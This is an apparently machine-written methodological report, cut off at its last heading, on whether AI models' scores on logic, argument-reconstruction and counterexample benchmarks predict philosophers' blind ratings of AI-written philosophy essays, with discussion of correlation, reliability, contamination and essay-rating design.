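# Do scores on logic, argument reconstruction and counterexample tests predict how experts rate AI-written philosophy?

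## The question and the measurement ideas it needs

Researchers usually measure what a language model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Philosophy mostly lacks an answer key because philosophers still disagree about questions such as whether humans have free will and whether consequences alone make an action right. Researchers can instead test narrower skills that philosophers rely on and that have checkable answers: formal logic, reconstructing the argument in a text, and finding a counterexample to a definition. A model's score on such a task is a *sub-skill score*.

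The proposal is only useful if models with higher sub-skill scores also write better philosophy. The most direct evidence would be grades that qualified philosophers give to open-ended essays without knowing who or what wrote them or seeing each other's grades. These grades are *blind ratings*, and the question is whether sub-skill scores predict them.

### Why use a stand-in

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" if it has no accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress on it by arguing. Most philosophical questions fit this definition. The paper's central claim is that arguments about such questions are easier to judge than the conclusions. For example, utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare, and one known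 objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of welfare are infinite. If an author has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases, a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can agree that this objection is nearly irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues concede that they can't give much theoretical justification for their claim. They support it instead by observing that both sides of a philosophical debate often acknowledge the same arguments as important, even though philosophers have settled few of their large debates.

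The same reasoning makes it sensible to rate essays. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on competence rather than agreement, but allows that a sufficiently wild conclusion is some evidence of bad reasoning. An essay rating in this sense measures the quality of the work, so a well-rated essay can still have a false conclusion.

Asking experts to judge every piece of writing would take a lot of time. For the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, now named LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), rating one critique of a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection has since grown to 2,140 ratings, which would take more than 350 hours at ten minutes each. For a validation set of roughly 50 arguments, four to six people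 rated each argument independently and then spent another 7 to 8 hours in discussion. A full essay would presumably take longer to rate than these single arguments.

Tasks with checkable answers are easier to produce and grade in large numbers. For *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) wrote a program that generates logic problems and used an automated theorem prover to verify the answers. They evaluated models on 1,500 problems and generated over 200,000 more for a training experiment. According to the 2026 post on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, current AI training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, and models are typically worse at tasks where neither experiment nor mathematics can confirm the answer. If a sub-skill score tracked essay quality, developers could use it for training and evaluation in philosophy, where they otherwise have very little reliable feedback.

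A single field can contain both checkable and contested questions. DTBench, a test of decision theory (the theory of rational choice), contains 407 questions with objectively correct answers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the test's creators set apart another 130 questions about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, such as what to choose in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted the choice. A model could answer all 407 correctly and still reason poorly about the other 130.

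Whether these test scores predict expert ratings depends mainly on whether skill at verifiable questions carries over to unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog describes a broader plan of Carl Shulman's that also assumes it does. The plan is to build AI systems that reason by different methods, find out which do best on verifiable questions, and then trust those systems on the unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog also raises the objection that good reasoning may differ between the two. In verifiable fields it may mostly mean fitting simple theories to data, whereas in ethics it may depend on starting from the right intuitions, and a logic test would not detect a lack of those.

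### What the items look like

A logic item from *LogicSkills* gives the model two premises, "All raths are uffish" and "Zindle is a rath", and six candidate conclusions. The model has to pick every conclusion that must follow from the premises. Here that is only "Zindle is uffish", and marking the answer requires no human judgement. The nonsense words stop the model from relying on facts about the world.

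*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tests reconstruction with arguments drawn from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One argument concerns the experience machine, an imaginary device that guarantees maximum pleasure but cuts its user off from reality. The model is given three statements: refusing the machine would be irrational if pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing it is not irrational, and friendship, knowledge and achievement have value apart from the pleasure they bring. It must then state the conclusion that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value. Because a correct reply can be worded in many ways, a second language model judges whether it matches a reference answer. Those judgments agreed only moderately with a human marker's.

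Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had models attack definitions. One model offered a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself as a counterexample to "A game is an activity done for fun". Poker is still a game, so the definition fails. All five human raters and the AI judge accepted this counterexample. The item has no proof or reference answer, and is checkable only in the sense that a competent person can judge whether a short case defeats the definition. The raters disagreed on many other items.

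Answers to counterexample items can therefore be checked much less securely than answers to logic items. The reason to include counterexamples anyway is that they are close to what philosophers do. Drucker and Mahowald trace the method back to Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates challenges the definition of justice as paying one's debts. His counterexample is a friend who lent a weapon while sane and wants it back while mad. Logic items have secure answers but are less like writing a philosophy essay. Rabern and colleagues present logical problems as proxies for deductive competence only. Kierans and colleagues likewise call argument reconstruction a proxy, because a model that does it well has engaged with a structured argument but has not shown that it can apply a moral theory to a new case.

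### Two tables and a correlation

The test itself needs two tables of data. Suppose there are four models, A to D. The first table holds their sub-skill scores, here as invented percentages:

| Model | Logic | Reconstruction | Counterexamples | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 65 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

For the second table each model writes essays on the same two questions, and the same two philosophers rate every essay blind from 1 to 10 (again, the numbers are invented):

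| Model | Essay 1, rater 1 | Essay 1, rater 2 | Essay 2, rater 1 | Essay 2, rater 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 |

The result of the study is the *correlation* between the two "Average" columns. A correlation, in its usual form (Pearson's), is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 when there is no linear relation, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line. With x for a model's average sub-skill score, y for its average rating, and x̄ and ȳ for the means over all models:

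r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

For the invented data, the numerator is 40 and the denominator is √(500 × 5) = 50, so r = 0.8. The only error in the prediction is that B is rated higher than A despite a lower test score. If their ratings were swapped, r would be exactly 1.

The sample size for this question is the number of models, and four are far too few to establish anything, even with a correlation of 0.8. If sub-skill scores and ratings were unrelated, and both roughly bell-shaped, four models would still produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, one time in five. More essays per model would make the averages in the second table more reliable but would not add any models.

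The LMCA score, as Epoch AI reports it, is also a Pearson correlation (multiplied by 100), but it measures how well a single model judges other people's arguments. It is calculated across arguments, between the model's ratings and the average of the experts' ratings. The correlation in the two-table study is calculated across models, and the experts rate what the models themselves wrote.

### Criterion, reliability and validity

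This report takes its vocabulary from psychologists, who have long had to relate test scores to outcomes they care about more. The *criterion* is the outcome a test is supposed to predict. Here it is the average essay rating, in the last column of the second table.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement noise. In the invented data, rater 1 gave A's second essay an 8 and rater 2 gave it a 4. If gaps like that are common, another pair of raters could easily have ranked the models differently, and no test can predict a ranking that changes with the raters. Real experts differ too. LMCA estimates that noise in its human ratings would limit even a model with ideal judgement to a correlation of about 0.85 with them. Sub-skill scores can also be unreliable, and noise in either table tends to pull the observed correlation towards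 zero. This is called *attenuation*, and there are formulas that estimate the correlation without it.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that a construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. Philosophical ability and skill at reconstruction are both constructs. A test may partly measure something other than the intended ability. In the experiment by Kierans and colleagues, models scored substantially higher on recovering an argument's premises when they were told how many it used, so the original scores had partly measured whether a model happened to list the expected number of claims.

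Kearns sets out two signs of construct validity. Tests of the same ability should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The first sign is weak evidence without the second. If models' scores on a counterexample test correlated as strongly with their scores on geography trivia as with their scores on logic, we would have no reason to think the counterexample test measured anything distinctively philosophical.

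*Predictive validity* is how well a test score forecasts a criterion measured later. When researchers measure both at the same time, it is called *concurrent validity*. Neither property guarantees construct validity or follows from it. For example, a reconstruction test that mostly measured tidy formatting might predict essay ratings quite well if raters like tidy essays.

Most of the data that researchers could assemble quickly would be concurrent, meaning that they would test today's models, collect their essays and compute r. In a strictly predictive study, researchers would fix the test items, scoring rules and scores, then record a forecast before the essays are written or rated. In the invented example, the best-fitting line adds 0.08 rating points for each percentage point of sub-skill score, so the forecast for a new model E with an average of 80 would be 7.5. Philosophers would then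 rate E's essays, and the gap between their rating and 7.5 would be evidence of how well the tests predict ratings.

Ideally, E should be a later model than those used to fit the line, because training can change the relation between sub-skill scores and essay ratings. Rabern and colleagues trained a small model on 100,000 examples of translating sentences into logical notation. Its translation accuracy rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, but its accuracy at judging which conclusions follow rose only from 36.7% to 39.7%. If training on one logic task can do so little for a closely related one, a developer who trains hard on logic could produce a model that writes much worse essays than its sub-skill score predicts. The study tested one small model and a narrow kind of training, so it doesn't show that frontier models behave this way. But a study that used only existing models couldn't detect the problem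 if they did.

Even in a careful study, noisy ratings can hide a real relation. General ability can also create a relation that is not specific to the sub-skills, since a stronger model may do better at both logic and essays. Writing style can sway the raters too, and blinding protects against this only partly, because it is often obvious that a language model wrote a text, as Cooper and colleagues found with LMCA.

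### Whether anyone has run the test

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have compared AI systems' scores on these tests with expert ratings of their philosophical writing, though a search can easily miss one. Existing work mostly provides either test scores or expert ratings. In a study by Xiaolan Ding and co-authors (2025), 16 philosophy scholars and students gave blind ratings to anonymized philosophical answers over three years. Takeshita and Matsuda, in *AI哲学者* ("AI Philosopher"), built a system that reads a philosophy paper and writes a commentary on it, but they had a language model rather than experts assess the commentaries. The Conceptual Reasoning Index scores many models on judging arguments, consistency and decision theory, but not on essays.

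The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organise, may soon supply a lot of expert judgement. It accepts essays until 31 October 2026, and its committee of philosophers, which includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, is due to announce results at the end of January. The essays must be primarily AI-generated, but the rules allow some human guidance, and a separate prize pool rewards creative methods. A winning essay will therefore reflect both the model and the person who guided it. To use the verdicts as a second table, a researcher would have to work out from the entrants' methodology reports which model wrote what and how much help it had, and would still need the sub-skill scores.

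## How logic, reconstruction and counterexample tests are built and scored

Many tests already exist for filling in the table of sub-skill scores. How informative a score is depends on how the test's makers check the answers and whether a model could earn the same score without the skill.

### Logic

*LogicSkills*, the benchmark that includes the item about raths and Zindle, has three tasks. Rabern and colleagues generate its problems with a program that pairs each sentence with a logical formula, so every item has an exact meaning. The program picks three to five premises that can all be true together, and the theorem prover Z3 searches for conclusions that follow from them. For every conclusion that follows, the program adds five of similar structure that don't. The Zindle item belongs to the *validity* task, in which a reply is correct only if it picks every conclusion that follows and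 no others. In the *symbolization* task, the model translates a sentence into a formula, and Z3 checks whether it is logically equivalent to the original formula, so an unusual but correct translation still gets credit.

The remaining task is to build a *countermodel*, a small imaginary world that shows an argument is invalid. Take the argument "All raths are uffish; Zindle is uffish; therefore Zindle is a rath". Two objects are enough for a countermodel. Both are uffish, only the first is a rath, and "Zindle" names the second, so the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The AI model lists which objects have which properties, and Z3 checks the list against the argument.

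GPT-4o got 86.3% of the validity items right but only 10.0% of the countermodels, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95.2% and 13.3%. An argument is invalid exactly when it has a countermodel, so these models presumably reached many correct verdicts without working through the possibilities. Average accuracy on validity was about the same in English (83.0%) as in the nonsense language (84.4%), so the models weren't relying on knowledge of the world. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored above 95% on all three tasks. Since o3 dates from 2025, today's best models would probably all score near the top of the whole benchmark.

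A model can reach a correct verdict through faulty reasoning. Suppose a model wrongly treats "All raths are uffish" as also meaning that all uffish things are raths. It would still correctly infer from "Zindle is a rath" that Zindle is uffish, and from "Zindle is not uffish" that Zindle is not a rath. The mistake shows only on items where the reversed claim changes the answer. For example, the model would wrongly accept "Only raths are uffish" as a conclusion, or infer from "Zindle is uffish" that Zindle is a rath. It would score high on a test with few such items.

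One remedy is to score the reasoning itself. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or fill gaps in them. The proofs are in a formal language small enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks each proof, ignores minor slips of notation and reports the first real error. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems scored by their final answers, the same three models scored between 87.6% and 91.5%. The proof task separates these models much better, but answer-only scoring can't account for the whole contrast because the two tests also differ in content. None of the 24 models tested, which were released between late 2024 and spring 2026, solved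 the hardest tasks.

ProofGrid also shows that writing proofs and checking them are partly separate skills. Models often wrote proofs containing a bad step that they rejected when given the same step on its own. A test with only checking tasks would not detect this difference.

Language models are less reliable than programs at grading the reasoning. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that reached correct final answers while skipping steps that its argument needed. Language models that judged such reasoning passed some invalid steps and failed some valid ones that were just condensed.

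Sometimes the answer key is wrong. Many older tests of inference in ordinary English take their labels from what typical annotators think follows from a text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example "Some students managed to pass the exam". Annotators may mark "some students failed" as following from this sentence because the sentence strongly suggests it, but it doesn't follow logically. A model could score well on such a test by copying common mistakes. This would be especially bad in a test meant to predict the ratings of philosophers, who are trained to distinguish what a sentence suggests from what logically follows from it.

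A model can also lose points for failing to give a usable answer, even if it has the skill being tested. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small model on symbolization and countermodels together, its validity score fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because the share of replies that picked any of the six conclusions dropped from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among the replies that did pick one, accuracy fell only slightly, from 37.7% to 35.0%.

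### Reconstructing arguments

Kierans and colleagues built their test from articles on consequentialism (which judges actions by their results), deontology (by duties and rights) and virtue ethics (by the character they express). A language model extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote each one with explicit premises and a conclusion. Expert reviewers kept about two-thirds of them, rejecting unfaithful paraphrases, arguments whose premises didn't support the conclusion, and arguments whose conclusion was trivial given the premises.

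Each surviving argument yields up to two questions. In the *forward* version, the model gets a source passage and the premises and must state the conclusion, as in the item about the experience machine. In the *backward* version, it gets the passage and the conclusion and must supply the premises. For example, it must explain why one must never use another person's body, labour or talents merely as a means without consent. One of the three premises in the reference answer is that people have a right not to be used in this way.

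Every question comes in four versions, which give the model the relevant paragraph alone, the paragraph with the name of the theory, the paragraph with short definitions of the concepts, or the whole article. The extra help made little difference.

The score is F1, which balances *precision* (the share of the model's claims that match the reference) against *recall* (the share of the reference claims that the model found):

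F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has only one conclusion and a model lists four, including the right one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Models often listed several conclusions in such cases. The twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and ten of them between 0.43 and 0.51. Every model did better on backward questions, by 0.08 on average.

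Much of this score depends on things other than reconstruction that a philosopher reading an essay wouldn't care about, such as how a model divides up its conclusions and how many it is asked for. One reference conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. Models often split this into a claim about deception and a claim about promises. Both halves are right, but the judge compares each one separately with the full conclusion, finds no match, and gives an F1 of zero. When Kierans and colleagues asked five newer models for only the most likely conclusion, GPT-5.1 rose to 0.667 on forward questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 0.200.

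Models can also score well without reading the source passage. Removing it from forward questions often raised scores and otherwise barely lowered them. In one condition, GPT-5.1 rose from 0.544 to 0.679. The arguments are well known and the encyclopedia is public, so the models could draw on what they had learned in training. Researchers call it *contamination* when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. Here the models may be relying on general knowledge of ethics, which helps in writing essays but isn't the ability to find the structure of an unfamiliar argument.

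The judge, itself a language model, is another weak point. It agreed with a human marker at a kappa of about 0.52. Cohen's *kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both markers accept half of the replies, they would agree on half by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 means that they actually agree on 76%. Random mistakes of this size would partly cancel out over many questions, but mistakes that favour some models would not. Kierans and colleagues warn that the judge might make such mistakes, because they chose it by its agreement with human marks on replies from only two models and it might handle the phrasing of other models less well.

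The narrow spread makes such errors more serious. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.03, and that judge error and variation between runs together add independent error with the same standard deviation. Half the variance in the observed scores is then noise, so their reliability is 0.5. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.12, the same error would leave a reliability of 0.94. A judge that can separate strong models from weak ones may therefore be too unreliable to rank twelve models of similar ability. A narrow spread would also weaken the correlation with essay ratings, an effect known as range restriction.

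To find out how much of the spread in scores was real, Kierans and colleagues gave each of the five newer models the format that suited it best, and all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. When all the models used the same improved format, GPT-5.1 led by about 0.09, almost entirely because of forward questions. The models may therefore really differ in their ability to draw a conclusion from premises, but the original ranking depends too much on format to be useful for prediction.

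Multiple-choice tests can be scored without a judge. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned annotated arguments into 112,212 questions in which the model has to choose a missing premise or conclusion. Some questions are about premises that support a conclusion only in combination, and others about premises that support it independently. A philosopher needs this distinction to decide whether refuting one premise defeats the whole argument. The wrong options come from elsewhere in the same argument, so a model can't find the answer just by matching the topic. They chose this format because an open question might have several correct answers. But a model that can recognise a missing premise in a list may not be able to think of it without one, as it would have to when writing an essay. The arguments also come from sources such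 as student essays, medical abstracts and political debates, which are rather different from philosophy papers.

### Counterexamples in mathematics and code

A claim open to counterexamples has the form "whenever the conditions H are true of something, so is the conclusion P". Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, define a counterexample as a case x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. For example, the claim that all continuous functions are differentiable means roughly that a graph without breaks has a definite slope at every point. The function |x| is a counterexample because it is continuous but has a corner at zero, where it has no definite slope. Anyone who knows the definitions can verify both facts.

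Sinha and colleagues apply the idea to computer programs. The model gets a contest problem and a faulty solution, and must write code that prints an input on which the solution fails. A script checks that the input obeys the rules of the problem. The faulty program and a correct one then run on that input, and the counterexample succeeds if their outputs differ. Any valid counterexample counts, so no one has to write an answer in advance.

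The benchmark is well protected against shortcuts. Sinha and colleagues had a model write a generator of random inputs without seeing the faulty program. They dropped the 58 of 403 items on which random inputs exposed the fault within a minute, since those items need no insight. They also used recent contests from a website that, for most of the faulty programs, doesn't publish the inputs that made them fail. The best models of early 2025 found counterexamples to fewer than 9% of the programs. Judging by its contest rating, one of those models could have solved nearly half of the problems from scratch. At least in those models, finding a counterexample was a different skill from finding a solution, so it is worth measuring separately.

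Models that judge mathematical statements about equally well can also differ in how well they give counterexamples. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known! Counterexample-Driven Conceptual Reasoning in Mathematical LLMs* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,216 statements from university textbooks on counterexamples. The model being tested judges whether each statement is true, and a second model checks whether any examples in its answer agree with the textbook's. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview had similar F1 scores for their verdicts, 59.0 and 60.1 out of 100. But only 19.7% of GPT-4o's examples fully agreed with the textbook's, compared with 39.8% of o1-preview's. Scoring only the verdicts would have missed this difference. However, the example scores may count a valid counterexample as a mismatch if it isn't in the textbook.

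Most of the statements are true, so a model that always answered "true" would have high accuracy. Li, Kuang and colleagues therefore report the average of the F1 scores for true and false statements. If 70% of the statements were true, this model would have an accuracy of 70% but an average F1 of only 41%.

In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) converted 1,058 of these problems into Lean 4, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. A model must propose a counterexample and then prove formally that it works. On the first attempt, GPT-4.1-mini solved 19 problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 61, and a model the team trained for the task solved 222. The general-purpose models may have found more counterexamples than they could prove in Lean, in which case their low scores partly measure their skill with the language. A verified proof establishes that some counterexample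 exists, but the model may have abandoned its original proposal and used a different one in the proof.

When no formal proof is available, a reviewer can still judge a counterexample separately from the argument for it. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of mathematical conjectures, a model reviewer is instructed to judge each counterexample verified, invalid or inconclusive. It can't reject a counterexample just because the supplied derivation is flawed, since the case may still refute the conjecture. It therefore has to recompute the decisive quantities from the definitions.

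### Counterexamples in philosophy

The most famous counterexamples in philosophy are the ones Edmund Gettier published in 1963 against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge.

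The story has the same form as a mathematical counterexample, where H is "this is a justified true belief" and P is "this is knowledge". The story largely stipulates that H is true. But nobody can derive that P is false from a definition of knowledge, because the definition is in dispute. The judgement that Smith doesn't know rests on intuition, and someone with a different intuition can reject the counterexample without making a logical mistake.

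Drucker and Mahowald tested this kind of counterexample for 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and knowing. One copy of a model proposes a counterexample to a simple definition, another revises the definition, and the process repeats. A rater can accept a counterexample because the definition is too broad or too narrow, or reject it because the definition already handles the case or because the case is confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the rating. To check its ratings, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had produced.

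The five people accepted 32% of the counterexamples on average, whereas Opus accepted 60%. A person and Opus disagreed in 108 cases, and Opus accepted the counterexample in 96 of them. Drucker and Mahowald therefore treat the validity rates that Opus gives as upper bounds. Opus also may not be equally lenient to every model, which could distort the ranking. Agreement among the people was weak, with kappa between pairs ranging from 0.10 to 0.38, so their judgments aren't a firm standard either. For example, they disagreed over whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child.

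Models can recite philosophical counterexamples too. A model asked to attack the definition of knowledge as justified true belief can retell one of Gettier's cases. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may analyse knowing, lying and consent fairly well just because philosophers have written so much about them. Newly invented or less studied concepts would better test whether a model can come up with counterexamples itself.

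If the same philosophers score the counterexamples by intuition and also rate the essays, their tastes could affect both scores and raise the correlation between them. Different people should therefore mark the counterexamples and the essays.

### ACCoRD and DTBench

ACCoRD, part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, compares a model's answers with each other because its questions have no answer key. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to "There are objective moral truths", and a separate copy, which can't see that answer, gives 0.5 to "There are objective moral truths and most philosophers will accept this by 2100". Whatever the truth about morality, at least one answer must be wrong, because the longer statement can be true only if the shorter one is. In general, P(A) must be at least as high as P(A and B).

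Cooper and colleagues had models write nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types, covering preference orderings as well as probabilities. The researchers ran these through an automated checker, then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index.

A model can be consistent without reasoning well. A model that answered 0.5 to every question would never violate the rule about A and B, though it would violate a constraint on three mutually exclusive possibilities. A model with absurd but coherent views would pass every consistency test. Cooper and colleagues therefore focus on failures, arguing that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, we can't by default trust its reasoning about them.

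DTBench has a conventional answer key. Its 407 scored multiple-choice questions are about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of it, will do. These questions can have correct answers even where decision theorists disagree, for instance when a question is about what one theory recommends. Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, wrote most of the questions, which reduces the risk that models had seen them before. A second expert checked every answer.

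According to Epoch AI, random guessing would score 40% on DTBench. A raw score of 70% is therefore only halfway from guessing to perfection, since (70 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.5. The best models already answer nearly all the questions correctly, so DTBench is no longer much use for comparing them.

### What a usable battery needs

Tests can only predict differences in essay quality if the models' scores on them differ. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider a test obsolete if most models score above 90%, but not if only the best two or three score around 95%. That is reasonable for a study that includes weak and strong models. But in a study of only the best few models, a test on which they all score around 95% is useless, and researchers would need something like ProofGrid's hardest tasks.

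The items should also be new to the models. For formal logic, a program like the one behind *LogicSkills* can easily generate new problems on the day of the test. For reconstruction, researchers could use papers published after the models' training data ends, or commission arguments for unusual conclusions. They should then rerun the test without the source text, as Kierans and colleagues did. If the scores stay the same, the models are probably relying on memory or guessing from cues in the question.

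Tests of each skill need several formats, so that a quirk of one format doesn't decide a model's score. Reconstruction tests could have models choose a missing premise, write one, and state a conclusion. Existing datasets provide plenty of material. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) puts 33 of them into a unified form covering 46 argumentation tasks, from finding arguments in a text to assessing their quality and writing new ones. If models' scores on two formats of the same skill hardly correlated, averaging them as a measure of one ability would be a mistake.

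The reliability of a score depends partly on the number of items in the test. If a model gets half of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is √(0.25/n), which is 6.5 percentage points for 60 items and 1.6 for 1,000. With 60 items, a gap of five points between two models could easily be luck.

A simple way to estimate a test's reliability is to split its items into two halves and correlate the models' scores on the two halves. If that correlation is r, the estimated reliability of the full test is 2r / (1 + r), so a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.75. Researchers have to calculate this for the models in their own study, because a test that reliably separates 24 very different models may fail to separate five similar ones. Splitting the items can't reveal a biased judge, since the same judge marks both halves, so if the judge is a model, people should also mark a sample of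 replies from every model in the study.

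## How to collect essays and have experts rate them blind

The essay ratings are harder to collect than the test scores because there is no answer key to check the raters against. The choice of questions, how models produce the essays and what raters see can change which model gets the highest ratings.

The most useful design to copy is that of *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote questions that students might ask after class, answered some of their colleagues' questions, and then chose between anonymous answers shown in pairs. Some answers came from professors and the rest from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The professors made 2,918 comparisons. When one answer was human and the other was AI, they chose the AI answer about 75% of the time, and even the professor who chose AI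 answers least often did so 56% of the time. The AI answers were only about 90 words long, so this result may not hold for essays, but most of the procedure would work for them.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should come from several areas of philosophy, since a model may be good at ethics and poor at metaphysics. The mix of areas also affects the correlation between test scores and ratings. If half the questions were about formal epistemology, which uses logic and probability to study rational belief, models with high logic scores would probably get better ratings. The tests would then seem to predict general philosophical ability better than they do. Researchers should decide on the mix before they see any scores.

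It's also important that the questions have no stock answer. In Meng, Ye and colleagues' three-year study, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), the 16 philosophy scholars and students who rated the answers also supplied the questions. Each year, every rater submitted at least two that they thought would best distinguish a human from an AI, and the group reviewed the list. One question was about the difference between Kant's categorical imperative and the utilitarian greatest happiness principle. Many textbooks explain this, so a model could do well from memory. Another had the writer defend the view that beauty is objective against a colleague who points out how much tastes differ between cultures and eras. This is better, though models have surely read replies to that objection too. Researchers could make recall less useful by adding an unusual detail,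 for example by asking whether a promise still binds someone who has taken a drug that erased the memory of making it.

Measuring the correlation requires questions on which some AI systems write better essays than others, and questions that distinguish humans from AI systems may not do this. Researchers could try the questions on a few models outside the study and drop any question that produces nearly identical essays.

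In the law study, the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer, seven as depending on a vague legal standard, and three as lacking a clear rule or precedent. The AI systems won about as often on the last two groups as on the rest, but those groups are so small that the study is much weaker evidence about contested questions than about settled ones.

### Producing the essays

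Every model should get the same prompt, word limit and tools. Salinas and colleagues told the models to answer as a contracts professor would in office hours, without bullet points or filler, in 50 to 108 words. The middle half of the professors' own sample answers fell within that range.

Tools can affect results a lot. NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could also consult the course textbook, but it won only about 40% of its comparisons with plain Gemini. If some models in an essay study could search the web and others couldn't, the ratings would partly measure the effect of searching.

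A model's settings can also affect its ratings. When Salinas and colleagues later used a language model as the judge to compare more systems, it rated Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly higher with reasoning mode on than off. The sub-skill tests therefore have to use the same model version and settings as the essays, or the test scores and essay ratings will describe different systems.

A model writes a different essay each time it gets the same question. Researchers should decide in advance how many essays to collect per question, start a fresh session for each, and send all of them to the raters, including the poor ones. They can discard failures such as empty replies, but only under a rule they wrote down beforehand.

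Picking the best essays by hand would favour models whose quality varies more. Suppose model A's essays have an average quality of 6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and model B's have an average of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If quality is roughly normally distributed, the best of ten essays will average about 6.8 for A and 7.0 for B, so B will look better even though its essays are worse on average.

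### Adding human essays

Human essays don't enter into the correlation across models, but they are still worth including as *anchors*, fixed points that help researchers compare ratings from different occasions. In the philosophy study, the same 11 philosophers, all with doctorates, wrote answers every year, and the raters scored these and a current model's answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which:

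| Year | Model | AI average | Human average | AI minus human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

The AI average rose by 1.50 points, but the human average also rose by 0.46, perhaps because the philosophers wrote better answers, the raters were more generous, or that year's questions were easier. The models improved by 1.04 points relative to the human answers, which is probably a fairer estimate. The 2025 lead is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than the philosophers, because many of the raters were students and Meng and colleagues don't report significance tests or how much the raters agreed.

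The study should state the conditions under which the human writers worked. Salinas and colleagues asked the law professors to spend at most three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, so the AI answers were compared with ones written in a hurry. For essays, a philosopher who has a week sets a very different baseline from one who has an hour.

Researchers also need to check that humans wrote the human essays. AI detectors are a poor way to do this. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026), researchers ran students' counterarguments through two popular detectors, whose outputs differed by 26 percentage points on average and by almost 80 in the worst case. They relied instead on an expert, who identified one of the 36 submissions as largely AI-written, and the student admitted it.

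Old essays are safer to use as human writing because AI is less likely to have written them. *Evaluating AI and Human Authorship Quality in Academic Writing through Physics Essays* (2024) assumed that students had written any essay submitted before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But raters may recognise a published essay, and models may have trained on it. Unpublished student work mostly avoids both problems, and so do new essays that philosophers write under supervision.

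### Preparing and assigning the essays

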